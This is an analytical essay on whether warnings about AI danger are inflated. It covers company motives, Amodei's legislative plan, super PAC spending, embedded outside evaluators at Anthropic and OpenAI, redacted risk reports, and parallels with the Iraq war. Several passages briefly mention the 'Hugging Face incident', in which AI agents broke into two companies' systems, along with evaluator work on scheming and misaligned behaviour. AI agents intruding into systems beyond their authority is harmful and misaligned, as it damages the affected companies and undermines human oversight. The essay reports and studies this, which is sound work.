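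The advertising may not work. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published a plan for AI legislation, but one morning's price can't show whether investors liked the talk of danger or had expected a stricter plan. Anthropic also has more ordinary ways to impress investors. Karpf notes that it boasted of a $30 trillion potential market before it sold shares to the public.

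Voters and politicians seem to dislike the message. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen says companies underestimated how much the public despises AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI leaders are becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington.

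### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. From 1953, cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about future catastrophes instead, so that discrimination, deepfakes and other documented harms look small. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of claim A, the extinction statement. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

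The order of events fits the distraction theory, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the extinction statement led von der Leyen to weaken the law. He also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although they were only two of its many signatories.

As Swoboda and colleagues analyze it, the distraction argument has as its premises that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about the future. Its conclusion is that present harms therefore get less attention.

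They find little support for any of it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They also think distraction would be a risky strategy for a company, since frightened politicians are likely to regulate more. They concede some real trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction.

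Both sides have a stake in which danger gets attention. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns about automated decisions affecting people now. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the moratorium letter. Legislators have limited time, so talk of extinction probably distracts them a little. To show that it distracts them a lot, critics would need evidence that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would. The evidence Swoboda and colleagues collected, which ends in 2024, mostly suggests that they don't.

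### Regulatory capture

The critics' most popular theory is regulatory capture. Lindsay is suspicious because the companies calling for safety rules are the ones those rules would protect from new competitors.

Safety rules can favor large companies because a fixed compliance cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. If a compulsory audit cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would pay 20%. Exempting small companies would remove much of this advantage, and according to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare companies that are not working at the frontier. Regulatory capture could still hurt a company about to reach the frontier, or open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

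*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports a good objection that David Sacks, a White House adviser, raised in September 2026. He asked why AI companies need the government's permission if they want to slow down.

Olson's work suggests that a company that slows down alone is the only one to lose customers, while its rivals share any safety it creates and can speed past it. Amodei makes the same argument when he writes that a single company's defection could put the public at risk. But companies can act alone. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

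### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei's November plan turned claim C, his call to slow down, into proposals for a law, so it is possible to check whom each part would help. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its terms:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
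- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
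- The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

These proposals do not look like a plan to protect Anthropic, because the burden would fall on the frontier companies, including Anthropic. Parekh thinks the second and fifth terms together come close to requiring a licence to train. The waiting period might hurt the leading company most, because the best model gives the most help in building the next one. Amodei also wants to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

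Other parts suit the company better. Anthropic already admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring them would place on its rivals a burden it has already accepted. To limit the pace of progress, Amodei would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards than cap computing power. This spares companies that have bought a lot of chips. He also wants to stop China from buying advanced chips and crack down on distillation, which means training a cheap model on the output of a better one. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. There may be good safety reasons for them, but they also serve the company's interest.

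Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of its own, of only 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the short length to pressure from investors and the race with other companies. Amodei says the period may grow. One might expect a company that thought the danger extreme to wait longer, even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, although waiting three months alone might only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

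Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter export controls.

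Rival companies were friendlier to the general idea. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. However, the essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on capability but no waiting period, role for government or means of enforcement.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had looked much less keen on strong rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,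 adds that the government would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed how much a block would harm the developer. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and the bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill, and one of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

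The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's interests affect what it asks for, but it doesn't fit the usual account of regulatory capture. A company that exaggerated the danger to crush its rivals would want a law that made it easy to block their models, but the draft would have made it hard to block anyone's. It looks more like the work of a company afraid of its own regulator. In this case, self-interest seems to have led Anthropic to ask for less than its warnings justified.

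### Election spending on both sides

The companies and their investors are also fighting over AI policy through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's estimate that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. Two networks supplied the money.

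| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic, which gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections; Amodei, who gave $1 million himself |
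| Spending on the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in New York City to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

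This is the open fight that Friedman's theory predicts when a few people would gain a lot and a few others would lose a lot. The spending achieved little. Leading the Future spent more on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, $4.8 million, than on any other competitive race in the general election, and he lost, as did most Republicans whom either network backed in close races. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Few people will study AI policy to save $3, but a data centre concentrates its harms on the people who live near it.

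Critics who attribute AI warnings to financial motives should also examine the financial motives of people who play down the dangers. Andreessen and Horowitz stand to gain if people think AI is safe. Brockman's position is odder, since he helped fund the campaign for light regulation and then co-signed OpenAI's call for shared limits.

### What a motive can show

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a motive should weaken a warning. The listener might think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then hear a scientist warn about it. If the scientist would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to about 31%. If the listener then learns that the scientist is paid to give the warning whether or not it is true, the estimate should go back to 10%. It should not drop below 10%, because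 a paid warning is just as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't.

Motive also doesn't change evidence that other people can check. The agents in the Hugging Face incident broke into two companies' systems whether or not Anthropic profits from saying so.

The three claims differ in how much they depend on trust in an interested speaker. People with no AI company to protect also signed claim A, so profit can't explain their support, though some of them have careers in AI safety. Yudkowsky, who made claim B, sells no AI and wants to shut the industry down, but his institute relies on donors who share his fears. Amodei, who made claim C, has by far the most money at stake. His argument most needs an independent check where it also helps Anthropic, as with his assurance that export controls can stop China from catching up while American companies slow down.

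## Who holds the information and who can check it

Open debate, the marketplace of ideas, is supposed to weed out exaggeration by self-interested speakers. Kaufmann explains that this should work especially well for decisions about war. Ordinary people can lose a great deal in a war, so the median voter, whose views are in the middle of the range, has a strong reason to question anyone who proposes one. But debate can only weed out exaggeration if people outside the speaker's control can see the evidence, and much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it.

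### Why debate failed over Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq, independent experts, inspectors and some journalists said publicly that the Bush administration's case was weak, but this made little difference. In late 2002, polls found that 70–90% of Americans expected Saddam Hussein to attack the United States sooner or later with weapons of mass destruction. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq that year, and none of them questioned the supposed nuclear threat. A year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons.

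Kaufmann gives five reasons for the failure:

1. The administration changed the question. The debate had been about how to stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought containment could do that. Officials asked instead whether anything could deter Saddam from attacking Americans.
2. The White House controlled the intelligence, so it could publicise the analyses that helped its case and suppress the others.
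3. The public gives a president more credit on national security than it gives outside critics, however good their evidence is.
4. The press, independent experts and the opposition party failed to check the administration, and may generally be too weak to do so.
5. The shock of September 11 may have made people less sceptical of both the warnings and the proposed solution.

Advocates can win an argument by changing the question, even if nobody changes their mind about the original one. Suppose 45% of voters want to invade Iraq to protect its neighbours, and 55% think containment is enough. If the debate turns to attacks on America, and this frightens a fifth of the 55% into supporting an invasion, support rises to 56%, though the people who switched may still believe that containment protects Iraq's neighbours.

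Kaufmann thinks the first four factors are part of the American political system, so similar failures could happen again.

### Whether leaders can create fear

In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Ronald Krebs and Kaufmann offered competing explanations of the role of the marketplace of ideas. Krebs set out his view at length in a 2007 article with Jennifer Lobasz. They argued that after September 11 nearly everyone in politics accepted the language of a "War on Terror", which left leading Democrats without an argument against invading Iraq that the public would accept. If so, better information might not have stopped the invasion. Kaufmann also thinks framing mattered, but in his original article he says the administration probably could not have made a persuasive case if the public had understood how weak the evidence was.

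The political scientist John Mueller doubts that leaders can frighten people at will. In *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics* (2018), he notes that the share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from zero the day before September 11 to 46% the day after. The attacks, rather than a speech, caused that increase. Americans have also ignored warnings about genetically modified food, and many remain unmoved by warnings about global warming.

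Mueller thinks the media have limited power too. Earlier coverage of the famine in Ethiopia had drawn little response, but the public reacted strongly to a three-day series that NBC ran in October 1984. Other news organisations rushed to cover the famine only after that reaction. Mueller concludes that a successful message has "struck a responsive chord". This claim is hard to test because anyone can make it about any message that succeeds.

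Kaufmann's polling figures partly support each of them. In November 2001, before the administration began its campaign, 74% of Americans favoured invading Iraq. Support fell to about 50% by August 2002 and recovered to only 66% by March 2003, so the campaign never fully restored the support that the attacks had produced. But the share who would invade without allies or United Nations approval rose from 20% in June 2002 to 55% in March 2003, moving toward the administration's position. These changes suggest that leaders can redirect an existing fear more easily than they can create a new one.

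A fear that starts with the public can still be exaggerated. Mueller puts an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist in the United States at about one in 4 million a year, but about 40% of Americans continued to worry that they or a relative would be a victim. He also finds that once the public fears something, leaders gain more by catering to the fear than by trying to reduce it.

### Framing and authority in the AI debate

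Both sides of the AI debate try to change which question people consider. Claim A, the extinction statement, was meant to turn people's attention from plagiarism or jobs to human survival. Opponents of a slowdown ask who will win if China keeps going. Either question can change someone's position without any new fact about AI. But no frame has dominated the AI debate as completely as one dominated the debate over Iraq, where few people disputed in the months before the war that Saddam badly wanted to attack Americans.

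Presidential authority hardly helps the people who warn about AI, and sometimes it works against them. Amodei can slow down Anthropic, but he needs Congress to slow down anyone else, and a White House adviser has already dismissed his plan as regulatory capture. Still, the administration is not uniformly hostile, since companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Company heads and Turing Award winners have a different kind of authority, because people assume they understand AI. LeCun has as much of this authority as Hinton, so it doesn't favour the people who warn about AI the way presidential authority favoured the case for war.

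### What Anthropic told the public

AI most resembles the Iraq case in who controls the information. Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but they can't see how a company's unreleased models behave or how much those models speed up its research unless the company lets them.

Anthropic's motives are more mixed than the Bush administration's were. The administration was accusing another country, while Anthropic warns about a technology it makes and sells. Anthropic has reason to stress the danger when it asks for a law and to play it down when it describes its own models.

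Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 seems to be a mild case of threat deflation, the reverse of what the White House did with its intelligence on Iraq. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it made the speedup look smaller and more certain than Anthropic privately thought.

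METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's main study covered the speed of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

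The estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run.

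This supports the point about faster progress in Amodei's call to slow down (claim C), but it is irrelevant to his fear of a botnet.

### Secrets that hide a weak case and secrets that hide a danger

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Secrecy was less of a problem in the spring, when METR studied how agents might misbehave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions.

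Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give the committee the unredacted report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

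A government or company may keep evidence secret because the evidence is weak. The Bush administration suppressed analyses that would have damaged its case. But some information is dangerous to publish. If Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing the method would help its rivals do the same, which would worsen the problem that Amodei wants to solve. Anthropic would also lose its lead, so it would have a reason to keep the method secret even if it thought AI was perfectly safe.

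Outsiders can judge secret evidence partly by how it affects people who have seen it and are free to disagree. Government specialists who had studied the evidence on Iraq's aluminium tubes believed the nuclear claim less than their political superiors did. METR, by contrast, was somewhat more worried after seeing Anthropic's evidence than the company had been in its public report. This suggests that the redactions do not conceal a weak case for the speedup. The evidence for this is only moderate, because METR says much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and evaluators who already feared AI might interpret it pessimistically.

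A company could remove more of the doubt by showing the full evidence to people whom neither the company nor the evaluator chose, and who would keep it confidential. Parliament was asking for something close to this.

### The terms of outside access

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside an AI company can look for problems while a model is still in training or in use by staff.

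On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

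On 12 September, Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The terms differ between assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

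| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some staff | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
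| What the evaluator can say about this | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |

Apollo faces a further restriction on publishing what it learns from conversations, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

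Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit, because the public knows least about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides the company's managers will see them, but that committee is part of OpenAI's structure.

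METR will begin its work at OpenAI by searching for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, guided by rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

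Other safety researchers were disappointed too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Those are reasonable answers for a pilot, but the current arrangements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

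### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

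Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November study, but it uses access and tokens (the units in which companies measure use of their models) that AI companies provide, and its work would be much harder without them.

Gyges worries that METR will be too lenient, but a critic who suspects threat inflation should worry that evaluators from the AI safety field will find the danger they expect. A rule against owning shares doesn't address the beliefs that evaluators share with their donors. METR is therefore fairly independent of Anthropic's money but much less independent of the outlook that Anthropic's founders share with much of the safety field.

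Not all of METR's findings support that outlook, since it judged the July models' catastrophic risk low and stressed how uncertain its speed estimate was. Still, an evaluation team would be more convincing if it included a few competent people who had publicly doubted the danger, because Team B showed how much the choice of members can affect a panel's findings.

There is also little agreement on what evaluators should check. An auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is therefore premature to talk of "verifying" safety, and she wants companies to publish more of the evidence. Until they do, two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same records.

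### Many critics, few with access

Counter-expertise requires knowledge, access and the standing to contradict a warning in public. In AI, many people have the knowledge and standing. LeCun and Marcus reach large audiences, journalists have challenged both the warnings and the companies' promises of openness, and officials hostile to the warnings can use the government's platform. The warnings about AI have met far more organised opposition than the case for the Iraq war did in Congress.

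Few of these critics have access to unreleased models, and academic sceptics mostly have to argue from released models and published papers. Researchers who use open-weight models can sometimes do better, as AISLE did when it checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos. But testing an open model can't establish how much an unreleased one speeds up research at Anthropic. Rival companies have the best information, because each can compare a competitor's claims with its own unreleased models. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's support for limits is therefore some evidence for Anthropic's claims, although both companies might share Anthropic's interest in the rules.

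The UN inspectors in Iraq were in a stronger position than today's AI evaluators. They could visit sites without the Iraqi government editing their reports, and they did not depend on its goodwill to keep working. They still failed to prevent the war, because American leaders and voters ignored them. In AI, the problem arises earlier, because a critic may be unable to get the evidence at all.

### A shock that increased scrutiny

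The Hugging Face incident is the closest AI equivalent of September 11, although it injured nobody. NPR reports that the attack shook the field and drew public attention to catastrophic risk. Cotra says that such incidents and faster progress persuaded some researchers and industry leaders that slowing down had become urgent. Advocates had given similar warnings for years with less effect, which fits Mueller's view that events frighten people more than speeches do.

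Kaufmann's fifth factor is whether a shock makes people less critical. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and Anthropic gave more outsiders access, and critics argued over nearly every detail of what the agents had done. Congress has not passed an emergency law. The shock increased alarm, but so far it seems to have increased scrutiny too.

Of the five factors, control of information is clearly present, and both sides use framing. The people giving the warnings mostly lack executive authority, and those who hold it sometimes work against them. The countervailing institutions are vocal but have little access, and the shock has had the opposite effect on scrutiny from the one Kaufmann described. These findings matter most for claim C and least for claim B. Outsiders with access have partly confirmed the speedup that Amodei described in claim C, but no embedded evaluator has yet published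 a test of his botnet forecast. For claim B, Yudkowsky's argument that superintelligence would probably kill everyone uses public reasoning that anyone can challenge.

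## Honest error or deliberate exaggeration

Outsiders who can show that a warning overstates a danger may still not know whether the speaker believes it. Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation covers both honest error and deliberate exaggeration, but the two need different remedies. An honest error calls for better evidence and analysis, but a liar already knows that the evidence is weak, so the remedy is to expose the lie. Critics who mistake an honest alarmist for a fraud will look for hidden motives and never answer the argument, while those who believe a liar is sincere will waste effort on sending new studies.

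### Between error and lying

Most research on how states misjudge danger attributes the errors to misperception. On this view, officials fit new facts to old beliefs, miss signals or fail to share what they know. Friedman, in his Cato Institute chapter, thinks scholars rely on this explanation too much, and he gives three reasons why they favor it. It flatters them by implying that they can help leaders judge danger better. It leads to recommendations, such as better intelligence, that threaten nobody's budget. It also lets them avoid the subject of dishonesty, which is hard to study because politicians hide it. Friedman believes leaders usually want a policy first and then find a danger to justify it.

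These are good reasons to suspect that scholars overuse misperception as an explanation, but they don't show how often leaders lie. A scholar who specialises in exposing threat inflation also has a professional reason to find deceit.

Mearsheimer says leaders use deception to spread fear when they see a serious threat that honest argument won't get the public to take seriously, and that they do it for the national interest, not personal gain. *Democratic Alarmism*, a philosophy paper that quotes him, objects that leaders also often use fear to stifle opposition and strengthen their own position.

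The start of the Cold War is an example of Mearsheimer's type. In 1947, President Truman wanted to send money to Greece and Turkey to hold off communist movements, but voters were tired of involvement in Europe. Rosenberg recounts that a senior Republican senator reportedly told Truman's team to "scare the hell out of the American people". Truman then presented the aid as part of a worldwide struggle. Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state, believed in the danger but left out the doubts, and he later admitted that the rhetoric sometimes had to be "clearer than truth".

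Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy at the Pentagon, told *Vanity Fair* in 2003 that the administration had settled on Iraq's weapons as the main reason for war because it was the one reason everyone in the bureaucracy could agree on. He had other reasons too, including Saddam Hussein's treatment of Iraqis. Officials could have sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons and still have stressed them mainly because it was convenient.

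The philosopher Harry Frankfurt added another category in his essay *On Bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it serves his purpose. President Bush answered "So what's the difference?" when the journalist Diane Sawyer pressed him, after the invasion, on the difference between Iraq having weapons and possibly trying to get them.

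Robin (2013), in *Bush Did Not Simply Lie in the Run-up to the Iraq War*, thinks this reply was fairly honest. Leaders who imagine a terrible enough danger demand less proof that it exists, and doubters then have to prove that it doesn't. Some of Robin's readers answered that Bush didn't care about the truth. Robin is right that many of Bush's warnings were openly hypothetical, but Rumsfeld stated as fact that he knew where the weapons were.

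| Kind of exaggeration | What the speaker believes | Example | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The whole claim | CIA analysts who accepted Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing missiles | Better evidence |
| "Clearer than truth" | The danger is real, but less certain than the speech suggests | Acheson on communism | Publishing the doubts |
| Convenient choice of reasons | The claim is true, but it isn't the only reason | Wolfowitz on Iraq's weapons | Asking for all the reasons |
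| Indifference to truth | It doesn't matter whether the claim is true | Bush's reply to Sawyer, on the harsher reading | Getting the speaker to commit to something checkable |
| Lying | The claim is false | An official who cites a document he knows someone forged | Exposure |

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to Acheson's kind of exaggeration. Unlike Acheson, they published the doubt that the title leaves out, in the book's online companion.

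### What people say in private

Comparing what people say in public with what they say in private can reveal a lie. A leader who tells the public that a virus kills 5% of patients, but tells colleagues that it kills 1%, is lying. Private papers are seldom so clear. Rosenberg quotes a memo in which Rumsfeld told his staff to "keep elevating the threat" of terrorism. The memo shows that he wanted to alarm people, but not that he thought the threat was small, since he may have thought Americans were complacent.

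The best-known early record for AI is a conversation on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, took part with Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator. The conversation was not fully private, because MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, and the participants approved a summary (MIRI, 2014). But Amodei had no AI company to promote at the time.

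Alexander uses this conversation to argue that the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. That is an overstatement in the case of Amodei, who disputes several of Yudkowsky's warnings in the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to make people happy by making them smile and later filled the world with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first misunderstand the world so badly that they posed no threat.

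Amodei was selective about other dangers too. He dismissed a worry about nanoscale computers, and he thought some officials were more concerned about synthetic biology than the evidence justified. This is good evidence that he doesn't accept every frightening story. He did accept that an AI that rewrites itself could change its own purpose through an error, and he thought it would be fairly easy to get people to act on safety. He has since become more worried, which may be because of the evidence, his position or both.

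Yudkowsky's private and public views match more closely. In 2013 he told the group that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, because civilisation could learn from them. He did not expect that, and his later public warnings rest on the same belief that people won't get a second chance. Critics can also hold him to the 2013 remark. If the Hugging Face incident turns out to be the first of several survivable disasters, he should become less pessimistic.

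An internal document from 2017 is stronger evidence about Amodei than the published conversation. Amodei was then working at OpenAI and had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies working with an international body like NATO. Amodei now calls publicly for something very similar. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman has since co-signed a call for shared limits on AI. He may have changed his mind in the past nine years, and the account of his earlier view comes from Hedley, who was on the other side of the argument.

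In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, they are understating their beliefs in public, which is the reverse of the usual accusation. However, Coxon named nobody, and in a company where worry is seen as a sign of seriousness, people may sound more frightened to their colleagues than they are.

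### What people give up

People can give warnings they don't believe, so it helps to look for actions that would make little sense unless the speaker believed the warning. One example is Coxon's departure from Anthropic after four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that his equity would have started to vest (become his) after six. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Researchers who have left Google over safety had usually worked there for years, so they had presumably already secured their shares.

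Coxon says he no longer has anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he could gain if frightening stories made AI companies in general look more valuable. But he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity.

Kokotajlo faced a more direct choice. He refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, and his refusal put about $2 million of his equity at risk. The relevant amount here is what he thought he might lose when he refused, not what he eventually lost.

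These actions are good evidence that both men meant what they said, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, but a person who put it at 5% might also give up $2 million to warn people. People also make sacrifices for false beliefs. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they were sure that Christ would return on 22 October.

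Departures are also a biased sample. A researcher who leaves because the danger seems exaggerated has little reason to announce it. Coxon's announcement received more than 115 million views, and that much attention can lead to a new career, although Coxon could hardly have counted on it.

Most people who give these warnings have stayed at their companies, and critics ask why they would keep building something they think could kill everyone. Coxon answers that many people at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic have but believe nobody else will act responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and said the company has no plan yet.

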